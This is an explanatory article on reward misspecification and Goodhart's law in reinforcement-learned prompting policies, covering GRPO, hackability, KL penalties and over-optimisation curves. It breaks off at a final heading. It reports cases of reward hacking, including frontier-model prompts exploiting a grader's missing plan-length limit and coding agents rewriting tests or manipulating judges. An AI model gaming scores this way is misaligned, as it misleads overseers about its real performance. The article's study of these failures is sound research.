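# Reward misspecification in learned prompting policies: terminal rewards, step bonuses and Goodhart's law

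## What a prompting policy is and how it is trained

A prompting policy is a small trained controller that steers a large language model, called the worker, by writing its prompts or choosing which operation it carries out next. The worker's weights stay fixed. Developers build such pairs because companies sell access to most of the strongest models without releasing the weights. A tax firm that wants one of those models to follow a particular filing code can change only the input text, and a prompting policy learns by trial and error what that text should be.

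The policy is trained by reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts at a task, a scorer (a program, a test suite or another model) gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the choices that preceded high rewards more likely. The reward is usually a proxy for what the designers want, such as software that works or a pupil who understands fractions. Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward and that goal that changes which behaviour scores best. A policy trained on a misspecified reward can score higher while doing the job no better, or even worse. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

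### Four forms

The simplest prompting policy, a prompter, writes one instruction for a whole task. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to do this. The model receives ten traces, each containing a question, the worker's reasoning and reply, the verdict and the correct answer. It then writes a single prompt that is used with every question in the benchmark. One prompt from its training on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, tells the worker to avoid words such as "probably" and "maybe", trace every step explicitly, and use a fixed wording for the last line. On unseen questions from Enigmata, a set of puzzles, the worker (OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b) scored 51.6% with the trained model's prompts and 44.8% with prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model. On the block-stacking problems of PlanBench, the trained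 model's prompts led to a score of 46.6%, compared with 58.1% for prompts from Claude Opus 5. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained a similar prompter at Google, described in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, by updating only the small model.

An advisor writes new guidance for each input. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter advisor to guide GPT-4o mini in writing reviews for particular people, whose tastes the advisor could learn only from its scores. One person, Matei, prefers ten-word reviews. For a review of *Frankenstein*, the untrained advisor recommended 500 to 600 words on themes and historical context. After training, it recommended 8 to 10 words and gave an example: "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read."

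An advisor trained with one worker model can help another. On tax problems from the benchmark RuleArena, an advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised the stronger GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test set had only 25 problems. Advice can also do harm. Before training, the advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 64.8% to 52.0%.

A controller picks the next operation and leaves the wording to other code. Yi and Song (2026) trained one in *HarnessMDP* that chooses at each step whether to observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. Some controllers make coarser choices. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026) describes one that selects among 729 ready-made configurations of a frozen agent.

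Finally, a tutor talks to a student simulated by a language model. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewards the tutor for the student's success and penalizes it for leaking solutions, while *PEARL* (2026) scores complete dialogues with a learned reward model.

### One repair as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of acting in steps when the results are uncertain. An invented controller for code repair illustrates its parts. A user reports that the function `median` returns 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The controller has five operations: `inspect`, `draft`, `test`, `revise` and `submit`. Each either sends the worker a prompt or runs the code.

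The controller first chooses `inspect`, which prompts the worker to read the function and describe the fault. The worker replies that the code returns a single item where it should average two. The controller then chooses `draft`, and the worker writes a patch that averages two items, but the wrong ones, the third and fourth. The controller chooses `test`, and the user's example fails with a result of 3.5. It chooses `revise`, which sends the worker the failed test and a request to correct the patch, and the new version averages the second and third items. Finally, the controller chooses `submit`, which ends the attempt. The scorer runs a set of tests hidden from both models, all of them pass, and the score is 1.

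The state is everything the controller can consult when it chooses an operation: the bug report, the replies so far, the current patch and the test results. The action is the operation it picks. The transition is the change from one state to the next, which here is mostly the worker's reply. An episode is the whole attempt, from first prompt to final score. Each step has a reward, which may be zero, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

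In symbols, the policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$. At step $t$ it draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state. The next state comes from $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the step earns $r_t$. An episode of $T$ steps has the return

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

and training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the expected return $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G]$ as large as possible. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts. With $\gamma = 1$ the repair above has a return of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it has $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, so a quicker repair would be worth more. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, report that work on language models commonly sets $\gamma$ to 1, since the episodes are finite.

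"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include any earlier information that still matters. Usually, the state keeps the entire history. In Liu, Luo and colleagues' *Prompt-R1* (2025), a small model prompts a large one over several turns, and the state contains all the small model's thoughts and prompts and all the large model's replies so far.

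The worker is part of $P$, which makes the problem different from ordinary language-model training. According to Yang and colleagues, when a model trains on its own text, the transition is fully predictable because the new state is the old text plus one more token. But a worker samples its replies, so the same prompt in the same state can lead to a good patch in one run and a bad one in another.

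An action can be defined as one token of a prompt or as a complete turn. The choice is partly a convention, since Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that both definitions give the same return when $\gamma = 1$ and the reward and stopping rules match. If a whole prompt counts as one action, each episode of the prompter of Singhal and colleagues has a single step. Questions about rewarding intermediate steps arise mainly for controllers, tutors and advisors that act several times.

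### Paying at the end or along the way

A terminal-only reward gives every step zero except the last, which earns a score $R$ for the whole episode:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(\tau) & \text{if } t = T-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ stands for the full record of states and actions. The five steps of the `median` repair earn 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

The final score can measure more than whether the task succeeded. Asawa and colleagues trained a multi-turn advisor for a coding agent with a reward of 0 for an unresolved issue and $0.5 + 0.5 \times (40 - \text{steps})/40$ for a resolved one, where 40 steps is the limit. A repair in 10 steps therefore scores 0.875 and one in 30 steps scores 0.625. On 49 held-out issues from one Python library, the worker alone (Gemini 2.5 Flash) resolved 61.2% in an average of 19.1 steps. With the trained advisor, it resolved the same share in an average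 of 14.4 steps. With the untrained advisor, it averaged 13.7 steps but resolved only 52.6%. Other rewards combine more terms. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* uses a reward that adds terms for success, a verifier's score and compliance, then subtracts for unsupported claims, tokens and delay. The designers of such a reward have to judge how much each term should count, such as a second of delay against a solved task.

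Designers choose terminal-only reward because a program can often check a finished result easily, while the value of an intermediate step is hard to state in advance. Inspecting the code first, for example, is worthwhile for an obscure bug but not for a spelling mistake. With terminal-only reward, the policy can learn when to inspect. Yi and Song give no bonuses for checking and revising because such bonuses can change which policy is best.

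The price is a thin signal. A controller that fails a forty-step repair learns that something went wrong and gets no hint whether it was step 3 or step 38. A dense reward pays intermediate steps as well:

$$r_t = b_t + \begin{cases} R(\tau) & \text{if } t = T-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $b_t$ the bonus for step $t$. If the designers of the `median` controller pay 0.1 for every use of `test`, the five rewards become 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 1 and the return rises to 1.1. Adding rewards to the original ones to speed up learning is reward shaping. The bonus can also follow progress. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), which concerns mathematical reasoning, a successful solution collects reward from 0 up to 1 as it goes, and a failing one may stop collecting at the point where it leaves the reference solution.

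### From scores to updates

The policy gradient is the rule that turns returns into changes of $\theta$. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the transitions:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the derivative with respect to $\theta$ removes every term without $\theta$ in it, including all of the worker's. What remains is

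$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ G \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

Each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more likely in that state, and the return scales the size of that change. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, estimates the expectation by running episodes and averaging. Training needs the worker's replies but not its weights or gradients, so the method works through a paid API.

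Raw returns make noisy multipliers. If scores are 0 or 1, successes push and failures do nothing, and an easy bug that almost any behaviour would fix pushes just as hard as a difficult one. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline and use the difference, the advantage, as the multiplier. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the RLPE prompter and the advisors above, gets its baseline from a group of episodes that all start from the same task. In its plainest form the advantage of episode $i$ in a group of $N$ is

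$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j .$$

Suppose the code-repair controller attempts the `median` bug four times and scores 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5.

| Episode | Operations | Score | Advantage | Advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inspect, draft, test, revise, submit | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | draft, submit | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | inspect, draft, submit | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
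| 4 | draft, test, revise, submit | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Every action in an episode receives that episode's advantage. The update makes all five choices in episode 1 more likely and both choices in episode 2 less likely. `inspect` appears once in a success and once in a failure, so the changes to its probability roughly cancel. `test` and `revise` appear only in successes, so they become more likely. The algorithm uses only the correlation between operations and scores in four episodes, with no representation of what testing is for.

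The last column of the table follows the original version of GRPO, which also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.5. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division because it can make updates unstable on very easy and very hard tasks, where the standard deviation is small, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and about 2.65 with it.

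In both versions, if all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of this as $p^N + (1-p)^N$ for a group of size $N$ on a task that the policy solves with probability $p$. At a 5% success rate, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight. Across the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, the paper puts the share at 44% for groups of eight. Bonuses for partial progress can break such ties, which is a large part of their appeal when tasks are hard.

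Many training runs add a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually its own starting point. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), standard implementations of GRPO include this penalty. Singhal and colleagues set it to zero, so nothing in their objective kept the prompter close to the prompts it would have written before training.

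### The score and the aim behind it

The policy gradient is computed from the reward $R$, whether or not $R$ matches what the designers want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses $r^*$ for the true objective, which is what the developers want, and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises. It calls a reward misspecified whenever $\tilde{r}$ fails to preserve the preference order given by $r^*$. Order matters because halving every score would leave the best behaviour unchanged, while ranking a bad patch above a good one would not. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while failing the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition.

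RLPE defines its aim as the worker's accuracy under a prompt across all questions of the benchmark. It defines the training reward as the worker's accuracy on the ten questions in the traces, because scoring every prompt on the full benchmark would have taken too much compute. Those traces include the correct answers, so a prompt that listed the ten answers could earn close to full marks in training and be useless afterwards. The reward did not rule out this shortcut, but the trained model evidently did something better, since its prompts beat the baseline prompt by 16.8 points on unseen Enigmata questions.

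Proxy rewards can go wrong through the choice of what to measure or through the measuring, and the repairs differ.

A scorer may accurately measure the wrong outcome. Suppose the hidden tests for `median` contain only lists that are already in order. A patch that doesn't sort its input will pass, and the report that it passed will be true. The review-length reward of Asawa and colleagues has the same flaw. It equals $1/(1 + |L - L^*|/L^*)$ for a review of $L$ words when the person prefers $L^*$. For Matei, the eleven-word sentence about *Frankenstein* would score 0.91 and a 550-word essay about 0.02, but ten words of gibberish would score 1. This hardly matters in an experiment on whether advisors can discover a hidden preference, but it would matter in a product.

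PlanBench's plan-generation task accepts any legal plan that reaches the goal, however long. Singhal and colleagues noticed only after training that many prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 told the worker to put every block on the table and rebuild from scratch. One prompt stated that "extra moves cost nothing". The paper describes this as an exploit that the frontier models discovered, but that overstates what they did, because the instructions to every prompt writer already said that a plan need not be the shortest. The trained prompter never adopted the trick, although it would have earned reward for doing so. When the evaluation was switched to a version that accepts only shortest plans, scores fell by 23.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 15.9 for the trained prompter.

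A scorer may instead target the right outcome but measure it inaccurately. The grader for BIG-Bench Extra Hard looks for a last line of the form "The answer is X." If that line is missing, it reads the first line of the reply and usually misses the answer, so a worker that reasoned correctly can score zero. The PlanBench grader treats any line that names a single action as a step of the plan, even if the line is part of the worker's visible reasoning, so a correct plan can fail because of the reasoning written above it. A prompt that fixes the format then raises the score without improving the reasoning.

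Asawa and colleagues point out that a single reply from the worker is a noisy measure of how good the advice was. Averaging over several replies would reduce the noise, but they found the extra calls prohibitively expensive.

We can tell the faults apart by asking which would remain if the scorer applied its own rule without error, as many times as necessary. The correct plan with notes above it would then pass. The unsorted `median` would still pass too, because the rule doesn't cover sorting, and only a different rule can catch it. The ten-question reward in RLPE can have either fault. Ten questions are a small sample of the right outcome for a prompt that describes a general method, and more questions would improve the estimate. But if the prompt lists answers, the score exactly measures the wrong outcome. Scoring each prompt on ten questions other than the ones shown would remove that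 shortcut and leave only the sampling error.

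## Why optimising a proxy harder can make results worse

A misspecified reward can be a good guide early in training, when most high-scoring prompts are better prompts because behaviour that earns a high score for the wrong reason is still rare. Training makes all high-scoring behaviour more common, including this kind, so true performance can rise, level off and then fall while the score keeps climbing. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

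### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation breaks the link between a goal and its proxy.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a score equals the true value plus random error, so selecting the highest scores also tends to select the luckiest errors. Suppose a prompter writes 50 prompts that would each get 60% of a benchmark right, and the scorer tests each one on ten questions. There is a 91% chance that at least one prompt gets nine or ten right, and the update will favour that prompt over others that are just as good.

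This wastes effort but does no harm by itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the disappointment. If the true value $X$ and an error $Z$ with mean zero are independent and normally distributed, a prompt with the score $\hat{x}$ has an average true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)} .$$

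If error accounts for half the variance in scores, a prompt that scores 20 points above average is probably about 10 points better. Higher-scoring prompts still tend to be better, so this error alone doesn't explain a fall in true performance.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy was accurate. For example, a learned scorer's training data might contain prompts of 50 to 300 words, among which the longer ones worked better. A prompter trained against that scorer may write 3,000 words and get a record score, even though the worker no longer answers the question. This can happen because the scorer fitted a straight line to a benefit that levels off and then reverses. It can also happen because conditions change at a threshold, such as when a prompt exceeds the worker's input limit and the software cuts off the end. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview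 of problems in the theory of rational agents, considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change in behaviour is abrupt.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so optimising the proxy may not improve the goal. In a log of past episodes, replies that contain "let me double-check" might be correct more often, because careful reasoning tends to produce both the phrase and the right answer. If a developer rewards the phrase, the prompter can learn to make the worker write it without reasoning more carefully.

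Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story they treat as possibly legendary, in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A prompter whose scorer is another language model could learn to make the worker add a note saying that an expert has verified the answer. This is adversarial Goodhart if a trained prompter counts as an agent with goals, and causal Goodhart if it doesn't. Developers face the same problem either way, because once they block that note, further training will reinforce any other way the prompter finds to exploit the scorer.

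### Hackable proxies

Designers might hope for a proxy that leaves out some details but never rewards a change for the worse. Skalse and colleagues studied when such a proxy exists. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains a $\pi$ and a $\pi'$ such that

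$$\tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

The set contains at least one change that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, since cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms. A reward for the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because a plan that scores higher than another never cleans fewer rooms.

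That safety disappears when the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing has an expected score of 0.6, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0. The proxy ranks the first robot higher although it cleans fewer rooms on average. Trained prompting policies also assign probabilities to their actions.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set of policies has volume, meaning it includes some policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities, then two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is the sum of each reward times how often the policy earns it, so it is linear in those frequencies. When two linear functions increase in different directions, some step always raises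 one and lowers the other. The result still holds for policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because that set has volume too.

For a finite list of policies, however, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in the proof and added a condition that rules out only a degenerate case. The theorem applies to a developer who picks one of fifty fixed prompts, but not to gradient training, which adjusts probabilities continuously. Even for the fifty prompts, the theorem doesn't identify which proxy is unhackable. To check a proxy, the developer would have to know how the true reward ranks the prompts, and would then have little need for a proxy.

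The practical consequences are milder than the theorem may suggest. A proxy is hackable if a harmful change exists, but training may never make that change. The definition even counts excellent behaviour that earns a low score and that training would never find, such as an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", but their proof rules out only a guarantee based on the reward alone. Developers can still limit the available policies or the optimisation, or test the result in another way. They can also use rewards that differ but rank all policies identically, as in potential-based shaping.

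### Where progress turns harmful

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true performance often improves before it declines. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, on average and with later steps discounted. This list of numbers can be treated as a point in space. The points for all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, and each corner belongs to a policy that never acts at random.

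Each reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy's point as far as it can in the proxy's direction. Once we leave out the parts of each reward that no policy can affect, the angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically.

In an invented two-dimensional example, a code-repair controller can take up to ten optional steps. Each step is either `revise`, which fixes faults, or `comment`, which adds explanations to the code. The true reward is 2 for a revision and 1 for a comment, but the scorer gives 1 for a revision and 2 for a comment. The angle between the two reward vectors is 37 degrees. Before training, the controller uses each operation once on average, so the average true reward is 3.

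While the controller has unused steps, the fastest way to raise the score is to add both operations, with two comments for every revision. The true value rises to 13.7 by the time the controller has no steps left, when it averages 3.7 revisions and 6.3 comments. After that, the score can rise only if comments replace revisions. Each replacement adds 1 to the score and subtracts 1 from the true value. Training ends with ten comments, no revisions, the highest possible score of 20 and a true value of 10.

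The limit of ten steps is a face of the polytope. In the interior, if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. At a face, the path has to turn and run along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further turn leaves the path less aligned with the proxy, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues. A fall is less likely when the angle between the rewards is smaller.

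Karwowski and colleagues tested for this pattern in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs and randomly generated transition tables. They drew pairs of random rewards, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and later fell. They describe this as happening "with high probability", which is strong wording for a rate of about one in five. The rate also depends on using random blends as proxies, whereas real designers make particular kinds of errors.

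The geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. Let $\eta_i$ be the occupancy measure of the policy $\pi_i$ after $i$ steps of training, let $\lVert \tilde{R} \rVert$ be the length of the proxy's direction within the polytope, and let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designers think possible. Training should stop at the first $i$ for which

$$\frac{\tilde{J}(\pi_{i+1}) - \tilde{J}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \tilde{R} \rVert .$$

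The left side is the score gained per unit of distance. In the `revise` and `comment` example, it is 2.24 on the first stretch and 0.71 once the steps run out. With $\theta$ at 37 degrees, the threshold is 1.34, so training stops where the true value peaks. If the designers knew the angle was below 18 degrees, training would continue under the rule, because the value under any true reward that close to the proxy would not fall.

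The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it often lost a lot of true reward by stopping too early. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in the cliff environments. The losses were uneven, and at least half the runs in the random environments lost almost nothing.

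The rule is also hard to apply to prompting policies. A state can contain a whole conversation, so developers could only estimate the occupancy measure from samples, which is expensive and noisy. They would also need a value for $\theta$, perhaps from experts who judge a sample of episodes. If that value is too small, the rule may offer no protection.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Language-model training more often uses a KL penalty. The exact formula for the best policy under this penalty shows how a rare exploit can come to dominate the policy's outputs.

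Consider a prompter that writes one prompt $x$ per episode. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability of that prompt before training and $R(x)$ its average score. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the objective is

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x) R(x) - \lambda \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} .$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$, written $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. Now define a new policy that multiplies each prior probability by $e^{R(x)/\lambda}$ and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

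$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda} .$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(x) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \lambda \log Z .$$

Substituting this for $R(x)$ in the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) .$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. For a controller that acts several times, the formula holds at each step if we replace $R$ with the best penalised return available from that step on.

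Suppose that the prompter can write three kinds of prompt. The exploiting ones get a high score from a weakness in the scorer.

| Kind of prompt | Prior probability | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Good | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploiting | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the weights are $0.50 \times e^{1.5} = 2.24$ for weak prompts, $0.49 \times e^{3} = 9.84$ for good ones and $0.01 \times e^{4.5} = 0.90$ for exploiting ones. Dividing each weight by their sum, 12.98, gives new probabilities of 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. The lower rows of the next table show the results for weaker penalties.

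| Penalty strength | Weak | Good | Exploiting | Expected proxy | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.446 |
| $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| $\lambda = 0.05$ | under 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

At first, good prompts mainly replace weak ones, and the score and the true value rise together. Later, exploiting prompts replace good ones. The true value peaks at about 0.52 when $\lambda$ is near 0.17. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the score has almost doubled, but the true value is much lower than it was without training.

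The scorer would have looked reliable before training, when the correlation between proxy and true value across the prompter's output is 0.90. Under the policy at $\lambda = 0.1$, the correlation is −0.78. As $1/\lambda$ grows, the expected true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and true value under the current policy, so it starts to fall when that covariance turns negative. A developer who validates a scorer only once, before training, will miss this change.

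*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same formula to compare two outputs. Applied to this example, the ratio of exploiting to good prompts is

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{exploiting})}{\pi^*(\text{good})} = \frac{0.01}{0.49}\; e^{(0.9 - 0.6)/\lambda} .$$

Good prompts start out 49 times as common as exploiting ones, but exploiting prompts overtake them once $\lambda$ falls below 0.077. If exploiting prompts were a thousand times rarer, that threshold would be 0.028. Rarity gives only logarithmic protection because the exploiting prompts' advantage in score raises their probability exponentially.

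In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) derives a more general version by splitting the reward into true quality and a spurious feature. Dividing the reward by a smaller $\lambda$ magnifies both parts, and the spurious one can dominate. Gans therefore recommends a larger $\lambda$ when the reward may be wrong.

In this example, the true value rises at first only because exploiting prompts are so rare in the prior. This early improvement doesn't follow from the geometric account, because the angle between the two rewards is about 104 degrees, too wide to guarantee any initial gain.

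### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with this model and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

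They optimised in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The $\alpha$ term stands for the early gains and the $\beta$ term for the growing damage. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

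Larger proxy models and more training data both reduced the damage from over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the replies away from those the proxy was trained on. Retraining the proxy on fresh replies should therefore help. Their formula implies that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, and using a new proxy in each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward.

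Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on the training settings. In the three-prompt example, too, changing $\lambda$ only moves the policy along a single path.

Later work supports the shape of the curve but limits how far it applies. Karwowski and colleagues found the same rise and fall in non-language environments, but only in a minority of cases. The finding about policy size rests mainly on two models, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail once models could manipulate the proxy, which theirs were too weak to do. By April 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* listed judge manipulation and, in coding agents, test rewriting as typical patterns, and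 argued that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Because the gold reward was itself a model, Gao and colleagues' curves also cannot show where human labels differ from what people want.

### When a KL penalty helps

A KL penalty works best when the reference policy rarely exploits the scorer and the scorer is accurate on the reference policy's usual output. Learned scorers are often accurate on that output because developers train them on it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the penalty's popularity to this, but notes that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

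The penalty's protection also depends on how large the scorer's errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain prompt once in a million episodes, and a fault in the scorer gives that prompt a reward of one million. A policy that writes it once in a thousand episodes gains an average of 1,000 per episode from it, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.006. The other 999 episodes can stay unchanged. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can always exploit rarer and larger ones, so the expected score can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the true value doesn't improve.

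If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, the expected true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the true value has no upper bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar divide without a KL penalty. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect, but if the errors have thicker tails than the goal, the highest scores can be negatively correlated with the goal.

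Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but using the highest-scoring one in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Many prompting policies avoid the catastrophic case anyway because their scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits the size of any single error.

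However, a bounded score doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. All the scores in the three-prompt example lie between 0 and 1, and the true value still falls from 0.446 to 0.24. The favourable theorem doesn't apply there because the errors aren't independent of the true value, since the only prompts the scorer overrates are the worst ones. Exploits usually have this structure, because a prompt that exploits a flaw in the scorer can score well without helping the worker.

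The penalty also applies to good and bad changes alike. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of faulty automatic checkers, points out that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. A strong penalty would have resisted the advisor's switch to the ten-word reviews that Matei wanted, just as it would resist an exploit.

The KL penalty can even preserve an exploit that the reference policy already uses. On PlanBench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrote prompts that exploited the missing limit on plan length, though neither had been trained on that reward. If developers trained either model as a prompter with a strong KL penalty, it would tend to keep writing such prompts, even under a corrected scorer. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a related problem in experiments where a stronger penalty lowered accuracy by holding the policy to its original mix of answers.

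Another problem for a prompting policy is that the penalty depends on how unusual a prompt is, not on what it does to the worker. "Extra moves cost nothing" and a harmless remark of the same length can be equally improbable under the reference policy. Both then receive the same penalty, although only the first changes the worker's plans.

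## Terminal scores that measure the wrong outcome

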